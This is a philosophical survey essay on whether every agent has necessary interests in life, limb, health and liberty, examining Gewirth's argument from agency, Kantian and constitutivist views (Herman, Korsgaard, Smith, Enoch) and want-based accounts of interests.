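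1. I act for a purpose that I have freely chosen.
2. My purpose is good.
3. There are generic conditions of agency.
4. Having them is good for achieving my purpose, whatever it is.
5. I ought to secure and defend them, unless I am willing to let my capacity to act suffer generally.

A *generic condition of agency* is something whose absence makes an agent less able to act, or to act successfully, whatever she is trying to do. Beyleveld deliberately leaves the details open. Human beings need air of a certain composition to stay alive, but an agent with a different biology might not. Peanuts nourish most people but endanger a few. So the list of generic conditions includes life for every agent but air only for those that breathe it.

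The phrase "whatever she is trying to do" sets a strict test. If a generic condition must make a difference to every possible purpose, life and a working mind qualify but a hand does not, because losing a hand does not hinder learning a poem. Defenders could reply that a condition counts if lacking it reduces an agent's prospects across purposes in general. That would include hands, but it would also bring back the question of how likely she is to have purposes that need them.

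Beyleveld calls the generic conditions "categorically instrumentally" good. They are instrumentally good because the agent values them for what they let her do, and categorically so because she must value them whatever her purpose. Money is also instrumentally good, but not categorically, since a hermit can do without it. Burri thinks agents value setting and pursuing their own goals for its own sake, but the first stage of Beyleveld's argument doesn't require this.

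The link between purposes and conditions is the same principle about means that requires the stranger to care about her leg or give up her swim. In *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013), Beyleveld says that an agent must accept a maxim if and only if failing to accept it would show that he does not understand what it is to be an agent. The principle about means seems to pass this test. A man who sees that he needs a ladder to reach the apples but thinks this has no bearing on what he should do has not understood what it is to try to pick apples.

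The most important change is in the "unless" of step 5. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth imagined someone who can escape a threat to his life only by doing one particular thing. Gewirth held that this person must accept that he ought to do it, and could refuse only if he were not even minimally rational or not "conatively normal" (roughly, if he lacked an agent's ordinary drives). Beyleveld does not assume that agents want to remain agents. Someone willing to lose her capacity to act can therefore reject the demand that she protect it without misunderstanding anything.

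This makes the first stage easier to defend but weakens the conclusion. The stranger has to accept only that she ought to protect her general capacity to act if she is unwilling to see it damaged. Her helpers can't ask her whether she is unwilling while she is unconscious, so they still have to presume the answer.

### Purposes that an agent despises

Piper rejects Gewirth's claim that anyone who has a purpose must think it good. People sometimes pursue goals they find contemptible and despise themselves for it, or notice with detached interest that they have a goal they do not care about. Piper thinks Gewirth overlooked these cases because he assumed that only desire can move anyone to act. Goals can also come from a resolution, an inference or another person. Even when an agent acts on a desire, desiring something is different from judging it worthwhile.

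A smoker might light a cigarette while wishing that he did not want it. Gewirth's defenders can insist that he thought it worth lighting in the very thin sense that step 2 requires, since he did light it. But then his freedom and well-being are good only in the equally thin sense that he can't smoke without them, and he might be delighted to find that the shop has run out of cigarettes.

Beyleveld's principle about means still holds despite this objection, because it applies to anyone pursuing a purpose, whatever she thinks of that purpose. The smoker must still find a lighter or give up the cigarette. But the objection defeats the claim that he must place a positive value on the means, which is the claim a defender of necessary interests most needs. A person can need something for his purpose and be better off without it, as with the man who needed a bus to the casino.

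Piper also objects to Gewirth's account of action as behaviour that an agent controls by unforced choice. Piper points out that many people act under duress nearly all the time, such as parents who give up a child for adoption because they are poor, or people who stay in abusive homes because they are threatened with violence. Either what they do is not action, and "every agent" leaves out a large part of humanity, or it is action, and freedom is not a necessary condition of acting. The second option is better for Gewirth, because he describes freedom and well-being as conditions of *successful* action as well as of action, and a woman whose husband threatens her will succeed at fewer of her own projects even though she still acts.

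### Zeke and the worship of Baal

Regan grants that agents regard their purposes as good, and asks what else this commits them to valuing, and how much. His main example is Zeke, whose only purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing the rituals Baal has commanded. Gewirth's argument requires Zeke to value a freedom that would serve a wide range of purposes, most of which Zeke does not have. Regan thinks Zeke need value only what he needs to worship Baal, and perhaps not all of that.

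Zeke can perform rituals only while he is alive, but this may not give him a reason to value his life. Regan, following Williams, notes that not every project gives a person a reason to stay alive. Someone may hope to eat at every three-star restaurant in France without wanting to live longer in order to do it. Similarly, if Baal commanded only "worship while you are alive" and Zeke expects to join Baal in paradise, Zeke's purpose gives him no reason to mind dying.

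Regan's other case is Joan, who wants to be dead. She must value her ability to kill herself, which she has only while alive. Yet it would be absurd to conclude that she must value being alive, because if she were not alive she would already have what she wants. So an agent can value an ability without valuing everything the ability depends on. Beyleveld's "unless" allows for Joan, because she is willing to lose her capacity to act. Gewirth's own claim that life is a necessary good for every agent is harder to reconcile with her case, especially as he thought suicide permissible.

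An agent might not value freedom of choice either. Baal may care only that certain bodies make certain movements at certain times. Zeke would then be content if the priests controlled him through electrodes in his brain, and might even prefer it, because a free man can be weak-willed. He might also welcome being compelled to worship Baal, because it would keep him from ever turning to Marduk, a rival god whose worship he thinks abominable.

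Gewirth would answer that freedom is a general disposition, so the freedom to worship Baal is the same as the freedom to worship Marduk. Regan finds this somewhat plausible at first for the psychological power of choice, but not at all for legal freedom. Many states have permitted the worship of one god and punished the worship of others. Zeke can want Baal's followers to be free from legal interference without wanting the same for anyone else.

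Regan traces the trouble to an ambiguity in Gewirth's claim that an agent "regards fulfillment of his purposes as good regardless of their specific contents". The claim is true if it means that an agent regards whatever purposes he has as good, but false if it means that every agent must think, "My purposes are good, whatever they may be." Similarly, everybody thinks their present beliefs are true, but nobody has to think that whatever they come to believe will be true. Zeke values his purpose because it is the worship of Baal. He can admit that he would value Marduk-worship if he were converted, and still hold that he would then be wrong.

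Any argument from an agent's future intentions to a present stake in her general ability to act risks the same mistake. Regan accepts that an agent must care about some of her future abilities, because action takes time. But she may care about them only for the sake of what she wants now. He imagines a woman whose only aim is to stop the Three Gorges Dam from being built. She will want a long, open-ended list of abilities, since almost any of them might be useful, but not the legal freedom to build the dam. She wants these abilities to protect the river, not to benefit herself, so if she loses them, the loss that matters to her is the damage to the river.

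### Prudent agents

Zeke is a fanatic, and Regan concedes that ordinary people have many projects and usually want to be able to pursue later ones they have not yet imagined. Bauhn (2024), in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, uses this concern to defend Gewirth. He argues that a prudent agent knows her purposes may change and wants to be able to achieve the new ones too. She therefore thinks of herself as an agent in general, not only as a carpenter or a philosopher. She might need a personal trainer to climb the Matterhorn, but as an agent she claims only the freedom and well-being she would need for any purpose.

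Bauhn describes most people's attitude to their future fairly well. But he reaches his conclusion by building concern for future purposes into prudence, following Aristotle's idea that a prudent man considers the good life as a whole. Zeke lacks this kind of prudence, and Bauhn has not shown that he contradicts himself by lacking it, so the argument applies only to prudent agents, not to agents as such. Regan similarly argues that any such defence has to assume that the agent wants to be free to pursue her future projects, whatever they turn out to be.

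Even people who care about their future purposes may exclude some of them. Regan's Zelda worships Baal but can imagine coming to believe in Marduk, and wants to be free to follow him if she does. She thinks the worship of Dagon is so degraded that she could take it up only if brainwashed or demented, and she does not want to protect her ability to do so. If someone reminds her that she might be mistaken about Dagon, she can answer that she might equally be mistaken later, and that a conversion to Dagon would more probably be an error than a discovery.

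Regan accepts that an agent may have to value more than the means to his own projects. A pianist who thinks about why playing is worthwhile may find that the same reasons apply to the violin, to poetry and perhaps to botany, and he should then value the freedom to do all of these. But if he thinks video games are a stultifying waste of time, nothing commits him to valuing the freedom to play them. How much freedom he must value depends on what he thinks is good and why, and agents disagree about that.

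### An agent with only one purpose

Regan's objection weakens the case for liberty more than the case for limb or health, because a law can permit one kind of worship and forbid another, while a hand that can burn incense to Baal can be used for other things too. If Zeke's rituals require two hands, he has reason to want two hands that would serve Marduk equally well. He does not value them for that, and would presumably trade them for a pair that worked only in Baal's temple, but no such pair exists. To this extent Gewirth is right that the means to one purpose are often the means to many. Imprisonment also usually obstructs many purposes at once, since it keeps a man from every temple in the city, although Zeke would have little to complain of if he could worship Baal in his cell.

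The overlap extends only as far as Zeke's own purpose. If he can worship by silent prayer, he does not need his hands, and someone disabled in both arms could worship as well as he can. Even the interest in life, which seemed to depend least on a person's projects, depends on whether she has a project she wants to live for, and very few people want to stay alive in order to cross a road.

Suppose the stranger valued only reaching the other side of the road when the car hit her. She then needed working legs, a clear enough mind to direct them, and nobody holding her back, all for about a minute. An illness that would disable her the following year, or a prison sentence starting the next day, would have taken away nothing she was committed to valuing. If she was crossing to collect a daughter she meant to bring up herself, she needed years of life, tolerable health and the freedom to come and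 go, but only for that purpose. Nearly everyone has some purpose this demanding, so imputing these interests to an agent is rarely wrong. But the imputation is right because of how much the purpose demands, and someone can be an agent without having such a demanding purpose.

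## Kantian and constitutivist views of ends no agent can give up

An agent whose purposes demand very little may need to value only a few things. Several philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant reply that, however few other ends she has, she cannot give up the end of continuing to act as a rational being. If they are right, she has a stake in her future as an agent as soon as she has any purpose, even an undemanding one.

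The best-known argument of this kind is in Barbara Herman's *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984), which interprets an example from Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). In the example, a prosperous man takes nothing from other people but has no wish to help them when they are in need. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone live by his policy, as if it were a law of nature. Kant thinks such a world could exist, but that the man can't will it, because he would be willing away help he may need himself.

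### A Stoic who refuses all help

Schopenhauer read Kant's argument for the duty to help others as an appeal to self-interest. On that reading, *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012) explains, the duty is a kind of insurance, and whether to take it out depends on the risks. A rich and healthy man who enjoys a gamble might reasonably decline. Herman therefore looks for an end that even this man could not give up, whatever the odds.

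People pursue their ends by using their own powers, things, and the services of others. A man who wants to depend on nobody can give up every end that requires other people's services, and Herman imagines someone stoical enough to do so consistently. He would like to climb a mountain and read Homer, but he gives up both because he would need a guide for one and a teacher for the other. Warnings about what he stands to lose don't change his mind, because he has already accepted the losses.

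Herman replies that the man's policy makes sense only if he values independence above everything else he might come to care about, and that he may find this hard to justify to himself when it means losing something important. He might also need help to keep to the policy, for example from a friend if he were in great pain and badly tempted to call a doctor. But a man with a strong will and simple tastes could probably live with both difficulties.

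Her main argument is meant to apply even to him. Suppose he falls into a flooded river and can't get out by himself. He can give up his walk, but Herman denies that he can give up his continued existence as a rational agent in the same way. Anyone who has ends, she writes, "has already willed the continued exercise of one's agency as a rational being". Since he will sometimes need other people's help to go on as an agent, he can't consistently will a world in which nobody rescues a drowning man.

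The word "continued" leaves the length of time unclear. A man who means to finish his walk by six has willed to be able to act until six, but that plan doesn't commit him to being able to act at seven. A dying man who wants his niece to have his house needs to remain an agent until he has signed the will, but he can then have no objection to dying that night without contradicting himself. Herman could answer that agency isn't a means that becomes useless once an end is achieved, because having ends consists in exercising agency. That seems true, but a person can accept it without having the further end of continuing to exercise agency. The argument from agency has the same gap between steps 4 and 5, and Herman's argument doesn't close it for someone who expects, and is content, to have no more ends.

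### True needs

Herman takes the phrase "true needs" from Kant and uses it for whatever an agent must have to function, or continue to function, as a rational being who sets ends. The Stoic in the river truly needs a rope. The would-be mountaineer only wants a guide, however strongly he desires to reach the summit, because he can choose another end if he doesn't get one. He truly needs food, even though he may want it less, because without it he will soon be unable to choose any end. Herman thinks morality requires help with true needs, while help with a mere want is usually a kindness.

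Herman's true needs resemble Feinberg's welfare interests, since both include food and basic health. But welfare interests depend on a person having other goals that they serve, whereas true needs matter because meeting them keeps in existence someone who can have goals. If Herman's argument worked, it would therefore establish necessary interests more directly than Feinberg's does.

Life is obviously a true need, and so is enough health to think and act. A hand is harder to include, because someone who loses one can still set ends. In *Murder and Mayhem* (1989), Herman described the wrong in violence: "Coercion involves an attack on agency; violence, an attack on its conditions." As Donald Wilson explains in *Murder and Violence in Kantian Ethics*, Herman thinks that lies and threats interfere with a victim's willing itself, while plain violence leaves the will alone and obstructs what it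 can achieve. A working body is a condition of *effective* agency. This covers hands, but effectiveness comes in degrees, and the more weight we give it, the harder it becomes to distinguish what an agent needs from what would merely be useful to her.

Wilson thinks a better guide is Kant's discussion of suicide and self-mutilation in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). There Kant condemns depriving oneself of an integral part of one's body, because this destroys a capacity for using one's powers. Wilson distinguishes "moral health", the basic conditions of rational agency, from "moral prosperity", which includes developed talents such as skill at the cello. He counts a leg as part of moral health, and would also count protection from depression so severe that it damages a person's ability to reason about what to do.

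This agrees with the traditional list about the leg. But Kant was arguing for a duty to keep one's limbs, and a person can have a duty to keep something she would be better off without. A sentry, for example, has a duty to stay at his post even when he would be safer leaving it. To show that an agent has an interest in keeping her limbs, Wilson's account would need the further premise that whatever damages the basic conditions of her rationality also makes her worse off.

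Herman accepts that some rational beings might never need help. They would be subject to the same moral law as people, but would have no duty of mutual aid. *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* calls this surprising, but it seems right, because a being who can't come to harm doesn't need rescuing. Sarah Clark Miller (2005), in *Need, Care and Obligation*, also ties the duty to finite beings, who have needs because their powers are limited. She prefers the term "constitutive needs", partly because it covers what a person needs to become an agent as well as to remain one. Sharon Street's keynote address, printed in a Northwestern University conference booklet (2018), was about how vulnerability belongs to agency.

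### Whose needs are they?

Sticker (2022), in *True Need in Kant*, argues that Herman and others have read their own theory into Kant. Kant discussed true need in only two passages of his published writings, both in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. In one, he says that how much a person should sacrifice for others depends largely on what that person's true needs are, and that each must determine this for himself. In the same passage he equates true needs with a person's own happiness and doesn't mention agency. Something can make a person happy without helping their agency, as drinking does for some people.

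In the other passage, on miserliness, Kant criticises people who allow themselves so little enjoyment of "the means to good living" that they leave their own true needs unmet. Sticker points out that this passage too is about enjoyment. He adds that Kant wrote "true need" in the singular in German, and that the standard English translation made it plural, which suggests a fixed list of goods. On Sticker's reading, a true need is one that a person prioritises in her own idea of happiness.

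Part of this evidence is ambiguous. As Sticker notes, the German verb for "determine", like the English one, can mean either finding out what is already so or making it so. A patient might be the best person to find out what her body needs, even though what it needs is not up to her. Sticker thinks Kant's general view of happiness favours the second meaning. There was also precedent for the idea that people's needs are not up to them. Johann Heinrich Schulz, a pastor writing in 1786, held that true needs concern preserving life and health and what enables people to be useful to others, and he contrasted them with needs of the imagination. But there is no direct evidence that Kant had read him.

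Sticker also thinks Kant's view, so understood, is more attractive than Herman's because it is less paternalistic. His example is a man who spends his life counting blades of grass and regards this as one of his true needs. Sticker thinks other people needn't plant a lawn for him and may decide which of his needs to help with. He would offer the man shelter and a hot meal. This is sensible, but Sticker's helpers also assume that some things matter to the man whatever his own priorities are. They may be relying on a well-founded presumption about what he wants, or on something closer to Herman's list.

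If Sticker is right about Kant, Herman can't claim Kant's authority for her view. She could still keep her argument about what having ends involves, because it doesn't depend on what Kant meant by two words. Sticker anticipates a similar reply and answers that a Kantian who made it would have to revise Kant's account of happiness and explain where these needs get their special moral standing. The first demand doesn't affect whether the stranger has an interest in her leg, and the second matters more for duties than for interests.

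Herman has since put less weight on need. The abstract of her talk *Challenges of Beneficence* proposes that helping should focus on "engaging with a person's ends rather than meeting needs". It doesn't mention Sticker or answer his criticisms.

### The end of willing correctly

Herman's later chapter *Obligatory Ends* gives a different reason why agents can't be indifferent to their own rational abilities. She compares the will to a teacher's power to grade by merit. A teacher who takes bribes for grades misuses this power, but is still exercising it and still falls under its standard. Herman thinks the will has such a standard too. A teacher can resign, but anyone who acts for a purpose is using her will, so she always has the end of willing correctly. Because people make mistakes, this end requires them to maintain the abilities that help them get things right, such as gathering information,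 imagining alternatives, deliberating and governing themselves.

This avoids the problem about how long a particular end lasts. The man out for a walk has the end of willing correctly during the walk, and will have it again tomorrow if he does anything then. But the argument supports an interest in sound judgement much better than an interest in keeping one's legs or liberty. A prisoner can will as correctly as a free person. The argument also doesn't clearly show that an agent must want to stay alive, since an agent who dies makes no further choices and so no incorrect ones. Similarly, a teacher can want every grade she gives to be fair without wanting there to be more exams.

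Wilson (2017), in *Balancing commitments*, discusses Herman's view that if a person needs an education to be an effective agent, it isn't entirely up to her whether to sacrifice it for other people. Wilson objects that others may need an education just as much, so somebody still has to weigh her need against theirs. Both are concerned with what she may do with something her agency depends on, not with whether she would be less happy without it.

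### Korsgaard on valuing the power to set ends

An argument in Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins from reflection. A human being who notices a desire can step back from it and ask whether to act on it. To act on it, she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks people find their reasons in their *practical identities*, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as being someone's mother, a teacher or a citizen.

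A person can give up any one of these identities, as when a teacher stops caring about teaching or a citizen emigrates. But if she gave up all of them, she would have no reasons left to act on, so she has a reason to keep some. Korsgaard says that this reason comes from her being a reflective creature who needs reasons. Anyone who treats her identity as a teacher as worth living up to therefore relies on the importance of being such a creature. So if she values anything, she must value her own humanity, by which Korsgaard, like Kant, means the capacity to set ends. In earlier work Korsgaard argued from the source of value. The far side of a road is not worth reaching in itself. If the stranger takes it to be worth reaching because she has chosen to go there, she must treat her own power of choice as able to make ends good.

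Critics have complained that Korsgaard's picture of a person stepping back from her desires makes them seem foreign to her, with no bearing on what she should do. Pendlebury suggests, as a reading of Kant, that reason can give desires their weight in deliberation even if they came from somewhere else. That would help with the early steps of the argument, but the final one would still need a defence, because the source of a thing's value need not be valuable itself. A headache makes aspirin worth taking, but is not itself worth having. Korsgaard can reply that a choice differs from a headache because the chooser relies on its authority. But a person can rely on an authority without wanting it to last, as when she obeys a caretaker government.

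Even if the argument succeeds, it concerns only the capacity to set ends, which is much narrower than a general ability to act. A woman who is paralysed and locked in a cell can still set herself the end of composing a sonnet. If that capacity is all she must value, she has to mind dementia and death, which would destroy it, but the argument gives her no reason to mind the cell. It would be odd to value setting ends without caring whether anyone ever achieves them, but she may be able to achieve her current ends where she is.

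### Whether reason tells people to pursue their own interests

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that the usual account of rationality doesn't imply that a rational person looks after her own interests. If it did, the preceding discussion would be unnecessary. The *instrumental principle* requires a person to take the means to her ends. The *egoistic principle* requires her to seek the greatest total satisfaction of her desires, and to prefer that total to any single desire that conflicts with it. The instrumental principle doesn't specify what her ends should be, so it can't require her to have the total as an end.

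Suppose a woman wants to stay out drinking tonight, run a race tomorrow morning and have breakfast with her sister afterwards. These desires have strengths of 5, 4 and 3, and if she drinks she can do neither of the other two. She wants to drink more than she wants either of the others, but the race and the breakfast together would satisfy her more, since they come to 7. If she goes drinking, she is taking an effective means to one of her ends. To criticise her, the egoist must also claim that she ought to care about getting 7 rather than 5.

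Egoists often deny that they are adding anything, because the total is just the agent's own desires put together. Korsgaard compares this with John Stuart Mill's argument that the general happiness is desirable because each person desires his own. But maximising the total may require leaving some desires out entirely, as happens here with the desire to drink. Egoists also sometimes say that the agent doesn't "really want" the drink. Korsgaard answers that someone who mistakes vinegar for vodka really doesn't want what is in the glass, but an addict does want heroin. If nobody could knowingly act against her own greatest satisfaction, the egoistic principle would only be a prediction about behaviour, not a principle about what anyone ought to do.

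Korsgaard calls "interest" a dangerous word here. It can refer to a desire, considered as a psychological fact, or it can imply that reason favours pursuing one thing over others. In the second sense, "pursue your interests" means "do what you have most reason to do", which nobody could deny and which doesn't imply anything about self-interest. Neither sense is the same as having a stake in something.

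So the stranger isn't irrational merely because she has a stake in her leg but would rather spend her strength on something else. A helper who says she must be is assuming the egoistic principle. Nor can a defender of the argument from agency assume that a rational agent cares about her life as a whole. Bauhn's prudent agent does, but Korsgaard's reasoning suggests that such prudence rests on a substantive view of what is good, and so needs its own argument.

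### Smith's ideal agent

Michael Smith asks what a perfectly functioning agent would have to want. His view is among the most ambitious forms of *constitutivism*, the view that some norms or reasons follow from what it is to be an agent. In *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, a lecture he gave in China in 2018, Smith says that a rational agent has the capacities to gain knowledge of the world and to realise her desires in it. An *ideal* agent has and exercises both to the greatest degree possible. She would do so whatever she wanted and whatever the world was like, so her success doesn't depend on luck.

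Suppose an otherwise ideal agent wants to believe that grass is red. She can't satisfy this desire and also know the colour of grass. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must also have a stronger desire not to interfere with her own ability to know things. She therefore leaves the desire about grass unsatisfied.

The same can happen over time. Someone might want, more than anything, to act now in a way that would wreck her ability to satisfy her later desires. To be ideal at every moment, she must have a dominant desire not to interfere with her later self, provided that her later self won't interfere with a still later one. Smith's ideal agent leaves next week's decision to the person she will be then, who can exercise self-control. If she instead aimed to minimize interference over her whole life, she might lock herself up tonight to stop herself from doing something worse next week.

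Smith adds that an ideal agent wouldn't let her capacities decay when she could maintain them. So she wants to help as well as not to interfere. These two desires come closer to the traditional list than anything in Herman or Korsgaard. A broken leg, an untreated illness or a locked door reduces an agent's power to realise whatever desires she may have, and Smith's agent minds this without needing to know what she will want. But Smith defines her that way, and Zeke can ask why he should count as defective for being able to realise only the desires he actually has.

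A critic could also use the example about grass against Smith, who assumes that an ideal agent is possible and infers that she must have certain desires. The critic could say that nobody can both know everything and satisfy every possible desire, so the ideal is incoherent and imposes no desires on anyone. Smith's agent has to give up on believing that grass is red, and it is not obvious why that counts as exercising her capacity to realise her desires "no matter what their content".

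Death is an awkward case for Smith too. He describes ideal agents as having and exercising their capacities at each moment that they exist. An agent who dies painlessly at forty may have satisfied that description completely. His remark about not watching one's capacities decay suggests that she should also try not to die, but this depends on the further claim that exercising the capacities for longer is better.

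Smith then extends these desires to other people. An agent depends on what the agents around her want to do, just as her later self depends on what her present self wants to do. If her neighbours merely happen not to interfere with her, her success is fragile. It would be more secure if they had dominant desires to help her and not to interfere. It would be most secure, he argues, if they were ideal agents too, because even in nearby possibilities where they lacked those desires, they could know what their ideal counterparts would want and make themselves act accordingly. He concludes that ideal agents want to support any agent's capacities and not to interfere with them, now or later.

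A difference in who benefits weakens the comparison. The stranger herself benefits when she protects her later self, but protecting her neighbour makes only the neighbour's capacities more secure. Her own would become more secure through her neighbour's good will, and a selfish woman with generous neighbours would enjoy just as much of that. Smith avoids this result by supposing that ideal agents with social desires live only among other ideal agents. But then whether someone is ideal depends partly on who her neighbours are, which is strange for a standard that is supposed to measure how well she herself functions. The part of his argument that concerns a person's own future doesn't depend on this extension to other people, and it is the part that bears on whether she has an interest, as distinct from whether others owe her anything.

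### Agents and shmagents

Enoch (2006) questions the whole approach. *Agency, shmagency* introduces the *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the features constitutivists say are essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells someone that they aren't really acting unless they value their humanity, they can reply that they are happy to do something very similar to acting instead. Enoch asks why they should care about being an agent rather than a shmagent.

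Chess is the usual comparison. A player who doesn't try to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing chess, but this gives her no reason to try unless she has a reason to play chess. She might prefer a similar game with different aims. If she also needs a reason to be an agent, that reason must come from somewhere other than the nature of agency, where constitutivists had hoped to ground reasons. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, directs this objection at attempts to derive norms from standards, motives or aims built into action.

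Many constitutivists argue that agency is inescapable. A person can stop playing chess, but whatever she does instead, she is still acting. If she asks for a reason to be an agent, she is deliberating and so already exercising agency, which means she has no neutral position from which to choose between being an agent and not being one. A critic can respond that being unable to quit an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to do it well. For example, a conscript who can't leave the army may still see no point in polishing his boots.

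Other defenders think the question needs no answer. Hille Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. Similarly, parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had any good reason to become parents. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, holds that we can sensibly ask what our reasons are only from an agent's point of view. He thinks some constitutivists are wrong to rest the authority of agency's norms on inescapability.

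These replies work best for a thin conception of agency. An agent will find it very hard to stop forming intentions, but she can quite easily stop caring about next year or wanting to be able to satisfy desires she doesn't have. Zeke forms intentions, but if someone tells him that a true agent also values a wide range of abilities, he can say that he is a shmagent in that sense and carry on as before. To rely on inescapability, a defender of necessary interests has to start from something Zeke can't avoid being, and it is then difficult to derive an interest in any abilities beyond those he needs to worship Baal.

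Enoch's question has less force against the claim that the stranger has an interest than against the claim that she has a reason to care about it. If losing a leg leaves an agent worse off, it does so whether or not she sees any reason to be an agent, just as a man who sees no reason to look after his health can still fall ill. But someone who argues, with Korsgaard, that the stranger has the interest *because* she must value her agency can't give this reply. If she can reasonably decline to value it, the helpers can't use that argument to impute the interest to her. They would need to show directly that losing some of her agency is bad for her.

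The appeal to inescapability is weakest for the interest in life. While the stranger is awake and deliberating, she can't help being an agent. But it doesn't follow that she must want to be one next week, and she can stop being one by dying. Regan's Joan, who wants to be dead, has to use her agency to bring that about. A constitutivist can fairly point out that she is still acting, and still answerable to the standards of action, until she dies. But she can meet those standards by deliberating carefully and taking effective means to her end, without wanting her agency to last any longer than that requires.

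## The view that interests depend on what a person wants

Some philosophers think that all of a person's interests depend on what she wants. If Joan has thought carefully and still wants to be dead, they would say that she has no interest in staying alive, because staying alive would serve nothing she cares about. On this view, the people kneeling beside the stranger are guessing at her wants when they assume that losing a leg would be bad for her. The guess is very safe, but it would be wrong if she wanted nothing that a leg could help her get.

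### Why a stake should matter to its owner

If interests are stakes, it seems that they must matter in some way to the person who has them, since a woman who bets a pebble she doesn't mind losing has risked nothing. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* quotes Peter Railton, who wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might completely fail to engage him, even if he were rational and aware. Fanciullo imagines Ann, whose job bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. If somebody insists that all three are good for her in themselves, Ann can fairly ask why this counts as *her* good. An observer who sets aside everything she cares about will probably base his picture of her good on his own upbringing or tastes.

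Philosophers disagree about how close the connection has to be. Dale Dorsey holds that a thing is good for someone only if she values it in the right way. Fanciullo objects that babies can't value anything in this sense, although health is surely good for them. He also imagines someone who spends her life eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment but never values enjoyment. It is hard to believe that her life goes no better for her than one spent staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo therefore requires only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

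Both versions concern what is good in itself, whereas a leg, like health in Feinberg's account, matters mostly as a means. So the demand for a connection is a problem for necessary interests only when a defender claims that losing an ability would be bad for a person even though it serves nothing she cares about.

The demand may also be too strong for theories based on wants. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory must allow that people can be alienated from their own well-being. A depressed man may not see why he ever wanted to finish his novel. If wants from the rest of his life count, finishing it may still be good for him, even though the prospect doesn't appeal to him now.

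### Williams on needs and reasons

Arguments of this kind often start from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons*, although that paper is about reasons rather than interests. An *internal reason* is one that a person could reach by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. Williams calls these motives her *subjective motivational set*, which includes loyalties, emotional reactions and long-term projects as well as ordinary desires.

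People can be wrong about their internal reasons. Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that a glass of petrol is gin. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he has. People can also have reasons they haven't noticed. Deliberation can do more than find the means to an end. It may show someone how to fit two aims into one week, or make him imagine a result so vividly that he stops wanting it. So the stranger may have an internal reason to save her leg even if she says she doesn't care about it.

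Williams then asks whether a person's needs automatically give him reasons. Suppose a man needs medicine but has no motive that taking it would serve. He is not mistaken about the facts, and he could not come to want the medicine by deliberating soundly from the motives he has. Williams assumes that such a case is possible and concludes that the man has no internal reason to take the medicine. Williams stresses that these assumptions are strong and that we rarely know them to be true. When we tell a man who denies caring about his health that he has reason to take his medicine, we often think that at some level he must want to be well.

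Williams rejects the reply that the man has an *external* reason, one that doesn't depend on his motives. His example is Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. Owen's family of soldiers insist that he join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams argues that a reason must be something a person could act on. To act on this one, Owen would have to come to believe in it, and a defender of external reasons has to say that he would reach that belief by deliberating correctly. But if one of Owen's own motives could lead him to the belief, the reason was internal all along, and if none could, he has nothing to deliberate from. Williams thinks that calling such a person irrational is "bluff", though we can still call people cruel, selfish or imprudent.

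Williams's argument implies nothing about interests without the further premise that something is in a person's interest only if he has a reason to pursue it. Williams doesn't assert this premise, and his example seems to count against it, since the man needs the medicine but has no reason to take it. A defender of necessary interests can accept Williams's whole argument and still say that the man will be worse off untreated.

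The best argument for the extra premise is that an interest should make some difference to what people ought to do, and an interest that gives its owner no reason to act seems to make none. But it could give other people reasons. A surgeon who cares how her patients fare has an internal reason to save the stranger's leg, whatever the stranger's motives are. It is also hard to see how the man can be "imprudent" if he has no reason to look after himself and his interests extend no further than his reasons. One plausible answer is that he is neglecting wants he will have later, when he is in pain, but then his interests are not limited to what he has reason to pursue now.

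### Why almost everyone wants the same four things

People who tie interests to wants can explain why nearly everyone has an interest in life, limb, health and liberty without any premise about the nature of agency. They can say that nearly any set of wants includes some that require these things. Suppose a woman has ten unrelated wants, each with an even chance of requiring two good legs. The chance that none of them does is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. If each has an 80% chance of requiring her to leave the house when she chooses, the chance that she could satisfy all ten while locked in is about 1 in 10 million.

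These figures assume that her wants are independent, and the exceptions will mostly be people whose wants are related. If Zeke's ten wants are all about silent prayer, he may not need his legs for any of them. If a person has only two wants, and they are unrelated, the chance that neither requires two good legs rises to 1 in 4. On this view, the four interests are extremely common, but a person could lack any of them and still be an agent.

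The explanation also fits the fact that the same injury harms some people more than others. A pianist who loses a finger loses much of what she cares about, while a singer may lose very little. If only the interest they share as agents counted, their losses would be equal. A defender of necessary interests can add the pianist's projects to that shared interest, but the want-based account explains the difference by her projects alone.

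This view can explain the interest in life by appealing, as Burri did, to the plans that death would thwart. In *Preferences, Death, and Killing*, McMahan (1992) considers a "desire-based account", on which death is bad only because it frustrates desires. Joan would have no desires for death to frustrate.

### What an informed person would want

The man with the petrol wants to drink what is in his glass, but drinking it is not in his interest, so not every actual want creates an interest. Defenders of the view therefore usually count what a person would want if she were fully informed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a version of this idea about reasons, the Deliberative Theory. On this theory, what someone has most reason to do depends on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, was thinking clearly and was free from distorting influences. A fact is relevant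 if knowing it would change what she wants.

To apply the same test to interests, we can ask what the informed person would want for herself as she actually is. This avoids the odd result that a lost woman has no interest in a map because she would not need one if she knew everything. By this test, the stranger who refuses surgery because she wrongly expects to walk sooner with an artificial leg still has an interest in the operation.

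But she might know exactly what it is like to live without the leg and still not care. Parfit points out a problem with replies such as "she can't be thinking clearly". If "thinking clearly" excludes certain wants by definition, the theorist has already decided which wants are irrational and is no longer relying on what clear thinkers happen to want. Otherwise, the theorist is only predicting that clear thinkers won't have those wants.

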